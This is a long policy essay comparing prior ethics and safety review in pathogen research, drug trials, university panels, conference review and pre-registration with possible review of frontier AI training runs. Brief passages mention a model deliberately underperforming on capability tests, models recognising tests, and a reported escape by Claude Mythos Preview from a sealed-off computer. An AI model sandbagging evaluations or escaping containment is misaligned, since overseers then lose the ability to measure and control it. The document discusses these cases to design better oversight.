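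### Dangerous pathogen research

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus or bacterium new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. This research may help scientists prepare for a pandemic, but a laboratory leak could start one. The US government paused funding for some of these experiments in October 2014, and the health department replaced the pause with a review framework in 2017.

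Under the framework, the funding agency, usually NIH, decided whether a proposal was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that might cause a pandemic. If so, the agency sent it to a department review group, which made a recommendation that the agency could reject.

Very few proposals reached the group. It had reviewed three by January 2023, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. *Research Reviews*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), gives a final total of four. Two of those had passed scientific review in 2013, before the pause interrupted them (ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*). Reason (2025) reported that the group let nearly all the projects go ahead unchanged.

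Perhaps hardly anyone was proposing such experiments, or perhaps NIH, which wanted to fund good science, was reluctant to refer them. Four cases can't show which, because nobody published a list of the proposals that NIH considered but did not refer. GAO recommended that the department define "reasonably anticipated" and share more information about its reviews, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. In 2026 GAO found that the department still did not always share key information about such reviews with the public.

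A new policy issued in 2024 covered more organisms and more kinds of harm, including harm to farming and the economy. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 and replace several older policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a different policy within 120 days. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* stopped new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and withdrew the notice that would have put the 2024 policy into practice. In June, NIH told researchers to search their own projects for such work and said it would accept no requests for exceptions.

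The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making an organism spread more easily or reviving an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. A single independent body must review work that might produce such an outcome, and should normally make its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases.

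The new policy makes it harder for a project to avoid review. Every applicant for federal life sciences funding must declare in writing whether the work could fall under the policy. The review body sees the declarations for proposals under consideration, and each year it may audit up to a quarter of the negative ones. A researcher whose experiment unexpectedly falls under the policy must stop and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. An AI board could fairly easily copy the audit of negative declarations, which would help with projects avoiding review, a problem the 2017 framework never solved.

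But the reviews have been slow to start. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that the projects NIH had flagged would stay on hold until NIH's own requirements were ready. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November 2026, still advised institutions to watch for those requirements. Some researchers have therefore waited well over a year for a review procedure.

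*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, puts the number of suspended projects at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It also reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that it would prefer the government to invest in safe facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

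The 2017 framework may have let dangerous projects through, and the 2025 pause probably suspended some harmless ones. Nobody has measured either error, but four reviews followed by 40 suspensions give little reason to think the government has found the right threshold.

### Advice before drug trials

Drug companies get official advice before they test a new drug on people. A company can ask the FDA for a meeting, which normally takes place within 60 days, and send specific questions with supporting data. It might ask whether its animal studies are sufficient, or what dose the first volunteers should receive. FDA staff usually answer in writing before the meeting, so the discussion can focus on points of disagreement. They must keep the company's trade secrets confidential. Companies can meet with FDA staff again before the later, larger and more expensive trials.

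The company may ignore the advice, but it must then submit its plan and wait 30 days. If the FDA doesn't object in that time, the trial may start once an IRB has also approved it. Combining cheap early advice with a firm deadline would suit AI well.

Prior review can still fail to prevent harm. In March 2006, researchers in London gave a new antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, a few minutes apart. All six suffered organ failure, though they survived. The British regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial, and the reaction had not appeared in animal tests. The official inquiry recommended that researchers in such trials treat one person first and wait before treating the next. A reviewer could similarly ask an AI developer to let a few isolated copies of a model work for a week before thousands of copies get network access.

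FDA advisory committees usually review a drug much later, when a company has finished its trials and wants to sell it. Outside experts question the company and FDA staff in public. They then vote on questions the FDA has written, such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and explain their votes.

The FDA doesn't have to follow its advisory committees' votes, but it usually does. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010–2021* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that the agency's decisions matched 88% of votes. The FDA approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported, but turned down only 67% of those they opposed. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found more disagreement, at 22%. In about three quarters of those cases, the FDA was stricter than the committee.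 The two studies covered different years and counted decisions differently, so they don't establish whether the FDA is usually stricter or more lenient than its committees when it disagrees with them.

High agreement doesn't prove that the committees have much influence, because the FDA and its advisers look at the same data and may reach the same conclusion independently. The FDA also chooses which drugs to bring to a committee, and it has been holding fewer meetings. But a public vote does make it harder for the FDA to go against a committee. In November 2020, no member of one committee accepted the main trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, as good evidence that it worked. When the FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, three members resigned, and the decision received far more scrutiny than it would have if the committee had met in private.

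### How far the comparison with AI holds

Reviewers in medicine and biology mostly assess narrow plans. A drug protocol specifies a substance, a dose and a number of patients, while a training run produces a model that people may use for almost anything. The 2026 pathogen policy is a closer parallel to AI review, because it covers experiments based on what they might produce instead of relying on a list of organisms. Its test is whether experts would expect the outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood", and AI experts would often disagree about that.

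The pathogen policy also doesn't cover AI itself. It generally doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even when it designs new biological agents, and applies only once a proposal includes plans to make one. A company could therefore train a model that excels at designing viruses without any review under this policy.

The pace of AI development is a bigger difficulty. A pathogen review is allowed 90 days, while Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement. IRB waits of two to six weeks would fit more easily into the planning of a large training run. Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster. Laboratory *E. coli* changed little between 1975 and 1979, so a few experiments could justify looser rules for thousands of scientists. A reassuring test of one AI model is weaker evidence about the next, so an AI regulator would need to repeat its tests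 before relaxing any rules.

Medicine also has far more reviewers. The 2,300 US IRBs have at least five members each, or at least 11,500 seats in total, though some people may fill more than one. Brundage and colleagues estimated that there were a few hundred outside assessors of frontier AI. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so one well-staffed national body could probably cover them, and it would avoid the contradictory verdicts of local boards. Finding members without ties to those developers would be harder.

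The comparison with frontier AI is weakest on leverage. NIH can attach conditions to its grants, and its draft biosafety policy would cover all relevant research at any institution it funds, including projects funded by others. The FDA decides whether a company may sell its drug, so the company has a strong reason to take even non-binding advice seriously. Frontier AI developers depend mainly on investors and customers, and can usually release a model without a licence. Pathogen researchers with only private funding are in a similar position. The 2026 policy only encourages their institutions to adopt equivalent procedures, and notes that stopping all such work would require new legislation.

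## Trials of ethics review for AI research

IRBs are not supposed to weigh the long-term effects of research on society, so since 2020 Stanford and several AI conferences have tried to weigh those effects themselves. Stanford holds back grant money until a panel has reviewed the project. The conferences review finished papers and decide whether to publish them. Both deal mostly with academic work far smaller than a frontier training run, but Stanford's scheme is probably the closest thing AI has had to a trial of prior review.

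### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began in 2020 as a partnership with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which gives grants for AI research. In *ESR* (2021), Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, who designed and ran the review, describe its first year.

Applicants attach a statement of at least a page to their grant proposal. They first describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then name principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. The founders added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue it was unlikely.

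HAI judges the proposals on merit and sends the ESR panel only those it wants to fund. The panel's members come from departments including computer science, anthropology, medicine and philosophy. At least two of them read each proposal, score their level of concern from 1 to 5, and write comments. Applicants see only the comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which applicants must reply. Its chairs then continue the discussion by email or in a meeting until they can make a recommendation. HAI releases the money only when this process is complete, so the ESR can delay a grant, but HAI makes the final decision on whether to fund it.

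One large project planned to build AI tutors and try them in schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers and which students the data would represent. It also worried that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would focus on those least likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, to test them with diverse groups, and to consult experts on educational equity. A reviewer of a reinforcement learning run would similarly need to ask what behaviour the scoring will encourage.

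In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. It asked for a reply from all 6 large projects and 10 of the small ones, or 39% of the total. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several. Bernstein and colleagues counted the concerns that came up in the seed grants.

| Concern | Proposals where applicants raised it | Proposals where the panel added it |
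|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Too few perspectives in design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

In 26 of the 35 proposals, the panel identified a risk that the applicants had not mentioned. These included 18 of the 25 proposals that it passed without asking for a reply. This is some of the better evidence for the ESR because it comes from documents rather than people's opinions of the process. It does not show how serious those risks were.

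### Whether the projects changed

Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey. Of the respondents, 58% felt the ESR had influenced their project's design, as did 67% of those who had to reply to the panel. All were willing to submit another project, though 37% of those who had passed without a reply would do so only if required.

Interviews with 16 of the researchers suggest a smaller effect. Four could name a concrete change they had made, and one of them was rethinking the whole project around privacy. Six were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work. Five thought the review had changed nothing. The remaining researcher had already collected the data the panel was asking about, so it was too late to change anything.

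All of this evidence is self-reported and comes from a small group. People may speak well of a process that has just allowed their grant to go ahead, and those who disliked it may not have answered the survey. A few had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. Nobody had recorded the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and no control group received grants without a review, so some of the 58% might have changed their designs anyway. The interviews ended in February 2021, too early to check whether researchers had kept their promises.

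A funder could run a better trial fairly cheaply by sending the panel's comments to a random half of its lower-risk projects before work begins, and to the other half a year later. Judges who did not know which group a project belonged to could then compare the designs.

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). The most common concerns were bias (80% of HAI projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). These percentages don't measure how many projects changed.

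In one case, a review led to further work on a serious danger. Researchers wanted to build an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. The examples in the ESR's instructions helped them see that somebody could use the algorithm to develop poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel encouraged them to do more. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They went back to the ESR, which developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

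A frontier review board would face a wider range of dangers, including models that act against their developers' wishes. None of the seven most common risks that Stanford HAI lists involves this.

Stanford (2023) reported that other programmes at the university were exploring the ESR and that several major tech companies, which it did not name, were using it as a model. Neither these companies nor any other university seems to have published results from its own version. Some large public funders have used a similar process. Under the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme, applicants completed an ethics checklist, and proposals in line for funding then went through an ethics review (*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*). Two or more outside experts examined the proposals that needed a full screening.

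A form may achieve much less without a panel to discuss it. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the risks of their projects. Most listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. Some later admitted that they had felt unqualified for the task. Those who went further had brought in specialists from other fields.

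### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 the NeurIPS conference began requiring every paper to include a statement of the work's broader impact, both good and bad. Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 papers that the conference accepted that year. The average statement was 169 words long. Authors effectively opted out in about 10% of papers, which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. Words for positive effects appeared more often than words for negative ones, though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure.

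Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Some authors described specific uses and harms, but others named a broad field without explaining how their work would affect it, or mentioned only benefits. In an earlier survey of 50 researchers, most had spent less than two hours on their statement. They had little reason to spend longer, because describing the dangers frankly could hardly help a paper get accepted, and a vague statement was unlikely to lead to rejection.

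The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. The statement was probably useful to readers, but OpenAI had already trained the model.

The organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. Under NeurIPS's current *Main Track Handbook* (2026), authors must complete the checklist and should consider possible harms, but they need not write a separate section about them. A reviewer who suspects a breach of the conference's code of ethics can flag the paper, and ethics reviewers then comment on it and suggest changes. Ethics reviewers cannot reject the paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases.

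Reviewers have found it hard to agree on which papers to flag for ethics review. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 papers. NeurIPS sent 882 of the papers to two separate committees, which flagged 23 and 22 papers respectively but agreed on only 3. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average, so the flags weren't random, but most of them depended on which committee read the paper.

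When two ethics experts reviewed the same paper, they also disagreed about whether it had an issue in about 26% of cases. Both found an issue in 39%, and neither did in 35%. The organisers missed some papers, and late in the process they searched for keywords to find work on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. In 2022 they checked 115 papers that reviewers had flagged without choosing an area of concern, and found no apparent ethical issue in 103 (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*).

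The share of papers with an ethics flag fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023. NeurIPS (2023) took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. Because reviewers flag papers so inconsistently, the drop could equally mean that they were looking less closely.

### Why publication is too late

By the time researchers submit a paper to a conference, they have usually collected their data, built their system and run most of their experiments. They can add a paragraph about risks in an afternoon, but replacing a dataset might take months. In 2021, NeurIPS accepted eight of the nine main-track papers with the most serious ethical problems after their authors made changes. It rejected the ninth because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final deadline.

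A rejected paper can also go to another conference. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, followed papers from ICLR, a conference that publishes its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. They found later versions of 446 rejected or withdrawn papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds. Of these, 217 had no relevant changes, 153 had mainly changes in wording, and only 76 (17%) had new methods or procedures, such as added safety tests or the removal of details that identified people.

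Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after their papers were rejected. One author who spoke to the researchers compared peer review to a "coin flip".

The 17% figure could understate the influence of ethics flags, since some authors may have abandoned a project because of one. The NeurIPS figures also suggest that many flags are mistaken, and in those cases the authors were right to change nothing. But some of the 76 may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons.

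The 17% counts visible changes, so it is better compared with the 4 out of 16 Stanford interviewees (25%) who could name a concrete change than with Stanford's 58%, which counts opinions. That makes the gap look small, but two thirds of the projects in those interviews had passed without a reply, so they probably had less to fix than papers with an ethics flag. These numbers don't prove that earlier review changes more, though it should, because more is left to change.

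Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper. They also suggest that conferences require an early ethics submission before authors may submit the full paper. That would give conferences some of a funder's timing advantage, at least with researchers who want to publish.

### Who could hold back a company's resources

A funder has more leverage over researchers than a conference does, because researchers need money to start a project, while a conference controls only the recognition they get afterwards. Bernstein and colleagues argue that the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) does not threaten academic freedom because researchers can look for money elsewhere, but this also limits a funder's leverage over a researcher with a dangerous project.

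Frontier companies pay for their own research, and they can keep a model or a method secret instead of submitting a paper. Some have set up their own ethics reviews. McKee lists one at Microsoft Research from 2013 and another at Google DeepMind from 2019. But a company can overrule a review that it set up itself. A closer equivalent to Stanford's arrangement would require someone who controls a resource the company needs to start its research.

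| Who could require a review | What they could hold back | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own managers | Staff and computing time | They can waive the rule |
| Investors and lenders | Money | They lose by delay, and others may step in |
| Suppliers of computing | Chips and data centres | They lose sales, and some are competitors |
| Government customers | Contracts | The company can do without the contract |
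| Regulators | Permission | They need a law |

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie review to allocating resources such as new staff positions. Computing time would be a better choice for frontier work, because no large run can start without it and managers already must divide it among teams. The panel could review a team's plan when it requests computing time, much as Stanford's panel reviews proposals when researchers request funding.

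Investors seem to be the natural equivalent of a funder, though they expect a profit and HAI doesn't expect one from its grants. An investor would pay for part of the delay but bear little of the harm from a dangerous model. Google can also fund training from its other businesses, so it may not need to satisfy a new investor. Suppliers of computing have more leverage because there are few of them. But Google is one of those suppliers, and a rival developer probably wouldn't want to show it a training plan.

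Governments have more reason to care about harm to outsiders. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which is mainly about AI systems in poorer countries, argues that anyone who pays for such a system, whether through a grant, a loan, a procurement contract or a national budget, should make independent evaluation a condition. A government that buys a frontier model could go further and require outside review of the company's next large training run. The company would probably accept if the contract was worth more to it than the delay. A law would also bind companies that don't want the contract. China already requires ethics review for some AI research, whoever pays for it.

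Without such a law, combining a company rule with outside contracts might work best. The company would release computing time for a large run only after an outside panel had finished its review, and the company's lenders and government customers would write that rule into their contracts. Managers could still break the rule, but they would risk losing money they had already planned to spend.

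## Studies of pre-registration

A developer can pre-register a plan by filing it before the results are in, without a panel or a contract. Readers can then check whether the developer reports the test it planned or a more favorable one.

### How a registered plan works

Medicine has the largest pre-registration system. A drug trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, gives the trial's purpose and design, who may take part, and which outcomes the researchers will measure. These include the primary outcome, such as deaths within a year, by which the researchers agree to judge the treatment. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) puts the number of entries at over half a million. Psychologists mostly use general registries such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, where they set out their hypothesis, methods and planned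 analysis. The registry dates the plan and can keep it private for a time.

Researchers may depart from a registered plan, but the original stays on file and they should explain each change. For AI evaluations, *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, recommends depositing a plan before collecting data, then a final report that lists every departure from the plan. Researchers can make both documents public or, if the content is sensitive, share them only with a review board or another trusted third party.

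A useful log also records what the researchers had already seen when they made a change. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a study of how AI systems learn to combine what they know, is an example. The researchers planned to look at no results until all sixty training runs had finished, but their software evaluated each model as it finished. They therefore saw outcomes before they corrected a total in their records from 1,224 to 2,448 and reached their verdict. They disclosed all of this and reported that the results had not led them to change the scientific protocol. The disclosure lets readers judge how much the lapse matters.

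In a registered report, a journal's reviewers examine the plan before any results exist. If they approve it, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. Reviewers can therefore correct a bad experiment before it is run, and the researchers don't need a striking result to get published. This is a form of prior review, unlike ordinary registration, where the plan may go unread until the work is over.

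### Twenty chances to be wrong

Suppose a treatment does nothing, and each analysis of the data has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. A researcher could analyze all the patients, then only women, then only patients over 60, then blood pressure instead of heart attacks, and continue until they had run 20 analyses. If the analyses are independent, the chance that all 20 correctly find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. If the researcher reports only the false positive, readers won't know about the other 19 analyses.

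Naming one analysis in advance brings the risk of a false positive back to 5%. Real analyses of the same data overlap, so 20 of them would usually produce a false positive less than 64% of the time, but a researcher could try 50 instead. This search for a significant result, known as p-hacking, need not be deliberate cheating, because each choice can seem reasonable when the researcher makes it.

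AI developers have the opposite temptation when they test for dangerous abilities, because they usually hope to find nothing. Suppose a model is dangerous, and any one version of a test would miss this 20% of the time. A developer that runs five independent versions and reports only the most reassuring one will have a reassuring result 67% of the time. Fixing the version in advance keeps the figure at 20%. An AI safety reviewer would worry more about this false reassurance than about false alarms, which are the focus of most research on pre-registration. The same logic applies to both, but the numbers from medicine and psychology do not measure how much pre-registration would reduce false reassurance.

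### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials with results published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

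Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If those teams had not declared a primary outcome, they might have been able to present their trials as successes. Among the earlier papers, 23% had not specified a primary outcome.

Registration may not have caused this large drop. Registration and publication date coincide perfectly in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials had more often compared new drugs with effective older ones, which would make a benefit harder to show, but the share using a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). They could not rule out better routine care, which leaves less for a new treatment to improve. Another possible explanation is that the institute had become directly involved in running most of the trials.

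Their list of trials gives two further reasons to doubt that registration explains the whole decline. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, when the registry opened, so registration can't have influenced their original designs. Also, 10 of the 17 early successes were improvements in things like blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which are easier to change than the number of deaths or heart attacks. Only 4 of the 25 later trials used such a measure as their primary outcome. With those trials excluded, based on a rough sorting of the list, the benefit rate still fell from 7 in 14 to 1 in 21, so the change of outcome cannot explain most of the decline. Registration probably explains some of it, but these trials can't show how much.

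### Psychology papers and switched outcomes

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers from the same period. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is hard to believe. According to Vaccaro, when a large project repeated published psychology studies, only 36% of the repeats found a significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. Still, the gap between 96% and 44% doesn't measure the effect of a fixed plan. Researchers choose whether to submit a registered report, and may do so for ideas they think could fail. Many of the registered reports were attempts to repeat earlier work, sometimes because somebody doubted it. The format also combines a fixed plan with a promise of publication, so it could reduce false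 positives, get true negative results published that otherwise wouldn't be, or both. A better study would assign similar projects to the two formats at random.

A registered plan also does little good if nobody reads it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks against its registered or published plan. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, the papers correctly reported only 76% of the planned primary outcomes and added 5.4 outcomes per trial without disclosing that these were new. The journals published 23 of the team's 58 letters.

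The journals were prestigious and had endorsed reporting standards, and the plans were publicly available. An AI regulator that collected plans would need to pay someone to compare them with the final reports, and to publish the differences even when the developer objected.

### Registering before the model exists

Language models make p-hacking much easier. Many researchers now use them to classify text or other data, and can reword the instructions and rerun the whole analysis in minutes. Ordinary registration depends on the data not existing yet, but a released model is always available, so a researcher can find instructions that give the desired result and then register them.

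Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register an analysis and a rule for choosing a future model, then run the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested this on two tasks where the effect a dishonest researcher might want was absent. In one, models checked for AI-written text in 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed. In the other, models judged which day in each of 100 pairs of food diaries had fewer calories. The second day was lower in about half the pairs.

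The team tried 11 combinations of instructions and settings on a series of models. They counted a result as false if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. A combination that produced a false result on one model failed to produce one on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%).

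They also followed their own advice by registering the protocol on 25 March 2026. Six days later, xAI released Grok 4.20, the first eligible model. Seven combinations had produced a false result on the model before it, but six of them did not on Grok 4.20.

Many of the diary results that the protocol blocked may have been luck. A model that guessed at random would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such results would disappear with a fresh set of guesses, close to the 73% in the study. Only 2 of the 44 results reached 59%, which Thomas and colleagues give as the conventional level of statistical significance. Blocking lucky results is still worthwhile, but the figures are weak evidence that instructions that mislead one model will fail to mislead the next. The study also covers only two simple tasks, each with a choice between two answers.

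Waiting for a better model without a commitment would not have been enough to prevent false results, because four of the six models released after the registration still produced one under at least one combination. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study would have waited a median of only about ten days for the next model.

This method works for outsiders but not for developers. On 25 March, xAI's staff could presumably already use Grok 4.20, although nobody else could. A developer would need to register its tests before the training run begins, when it has no model to try them on. A review board could then read the test plan and the training plan together.

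### Thousands of defensible experiments

Vaccaro argues for pre-registering experiments on AI agents, such as studies of how they negotiate or make decisions. To show how much the set-up matters, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three styles of instruction, five questions and several other choices. Across these versions, the usual index of anchoring ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the irrelevant number, to above 1. In people, it falls between about 0.3 and 0.6.

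A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and report that a finding held "across three models". Vaccaro's demonstration shows that such choices matter a great deal, but it did not test whether pre-registration leads to more reliable findings.

In Vaccaro's template, researchers state the exact version of the model, the word-for-word instructions, the settings, the number of retries and how they will treat refusals. They also state how many versions they tried beforehand. They may adapt as they go if they write the rule first. For example, they could specify that they will give the model more background text if it scores below 20% in a pilot.

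Few AI researchers face any pressure to pre-register their studies. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) note in *Reproducibility* that AI publication venues did not require pre-registration, and that the pre-registration workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 were small experiments with few submissions. They want pre-registration to be mandatory, though they cite evidence that it can make projects longer and more stressful. The researchers who reported these drawbacks still recommended the practice overall.

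### Standards for dangerous-capability tests

Frontier developers usually publish their safety tests in a report alongside a new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Two of the criteria address the risk that developers change their standards after seeing the results. Developers should state which scores would suggest that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before or after the test. They should also state what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion, and whether they had registered this publicly or with a credible third party.

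McCaslin and colleagues illustrate both with invented examples. In one, a developer registers that a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, while a higher score would require further testing. In the other, a developer tells the UK and US government AI institutes beforehand that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One is that the model improves novices' performance by 30 percentage points or more.

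A developer can earn full credit on the second criterion by disclosing that it did not register anything. The disclosure is still useful to readers because having to repeat it in every report may eventually push the developer to start registering.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers AI testing more generally. Its framework includes the protocol, scoring and checks that evaluators should settle before a test, and its online tool gathers what is publicly known about each result. Across 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and about 102,000 results, the field for a pre-registration link was always empty. Some tests may still have been pre-registered, because the tool collects information from existing databases that may not record such links. Carro and colleagues mention that the UK AI Security Institute uses pre-registration in its evaluations. But a reader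 who wants to compare a published score with an earlier plan will almost never find the plan.

### A plan for one training run

A developer could state in advance which result would change its decision. The company described earlier, which is planning an RL run to make a model better at finding software flaws, could submit a plan like this one before the run. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | What the company commits to |
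|---|---|
| Test | Breaking into 50 simulated company networks that the training team has never seen |
| Timing | At three set points during the run, and at the end |
| Method | Five listed set-ups, with the model's safeguards off and ten attempts per network |
| Score | The number of networks entered, using the set-up with the highest total |
| Forecast | 12 to 20 networks by the end |
| Fewer than 15 | Continue as planned |
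| 15 to 29 | Pause until outside security experts have tested the model |
| 30 or more | Stop the run, and keep the model out of internal use until the experts are satisfied with the safeguards |
| Technical failures | Repeat the test if more than 5% of attempts crash, and pause until it works |

Using the highest total removes the incentive to search the set-ups for a low score. If each set-up independently missed a dangerous model 20% of the time, all five would miss it only about 0.03% of the time. The true figure would be higher because the set-ups share weaknesses, and a model that deliberately underperformed could do so in all of them. The rule will also cause more false alarms, so the middle result leads to a pause instead of ending the project.

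If the model enters 25 networks, the company's forecast was badly wrong, and reviewers should also trust its forecast for the next run less. Almost no record exists today of how well each developer predicts its own models, but several years of such forecasts would give a review board one.

The company could publish the thresholds but give the networks only to a government institute, to keep them from leaking into training data. If it doesn't want to show anyone the plan yet, it can seal the document cryptographically and still prove its date. A regulator that requires notice of large training runs could ask for the plan at the same time.

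Some changes will be necessary. For example, if the model begins to recognise the simulated networks as a test halfway through the run, the company should switch to more realistic ones, but record the date, the reason and the scores it had already seen. It should report the results of both tests. If the old test's results would require a pause and the new one's wouldn't, an outsider should decide whether the change was justified.

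### Cheap experiments, secret trials and surprises

Some economists see little benefit in registering an AI experiment that takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar, an argument Vaccaro quotes from Horton and colleagues. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to keep running experiments until one gives the desired result. Horton and colleagues have a point when outsiders can use the same model, because outsiders can then rerun the experiment with their own instructions, which may be a better check than any registered plan. But outsiders usually can't use a model that is still in training or in internal use. The training run is also expensive, and nobody will repeat it to see whether the developer was honest.

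It is harder to stop researchers from exploring in secret and registering only what worked. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, reports that its plan was on OSF before the preprint appeared. A time stamp is not enough, though, because readers also need to know whether the plan came before the researchers saw their data. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to confirm that data collection has not begun and to describe their earlier trials, but they could lie about both.

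Researchers could also register many plans and show only the one that matched their results. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-identical submissions, while OSF makes every plan public after a set period. As another defence, Carro and colleagues suggest letting reviewers ask for small changes to the plan, because someone who has secretly finished the study can't easily go back and make them.

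Frontier developers may be easier to check than a lone academic. Large tests use a lot of computing time and leave logs, which an embedded evaluator (an outsider with access similar to an employee's) could compare with the plan. The developer would have to keep logs of small trials as well as large ones, and let the evaluator see them.

Others worry that fixed plans discourage researchers from noticing surprises, which have led to some of the most important findings about AI. Registration lets researchers explore freely, as long as they say which results they had planned to look for. They can then test a surprise properly in a second registered study.

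In safety work, waiting for that second study could be dangerous. Anthropic did not foresee the worst incidents with Claude Mythos Preview, such as the escape from a sealed-off computer. A developer should act on such an incident immediately, whatever its plan says about test scores. A sensible rule would allow the developer to become more cautious at any time because of unplanned evidence, but never to use that evidence to avoid a pause that the plan requires.

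### Honest reports of unsafe models

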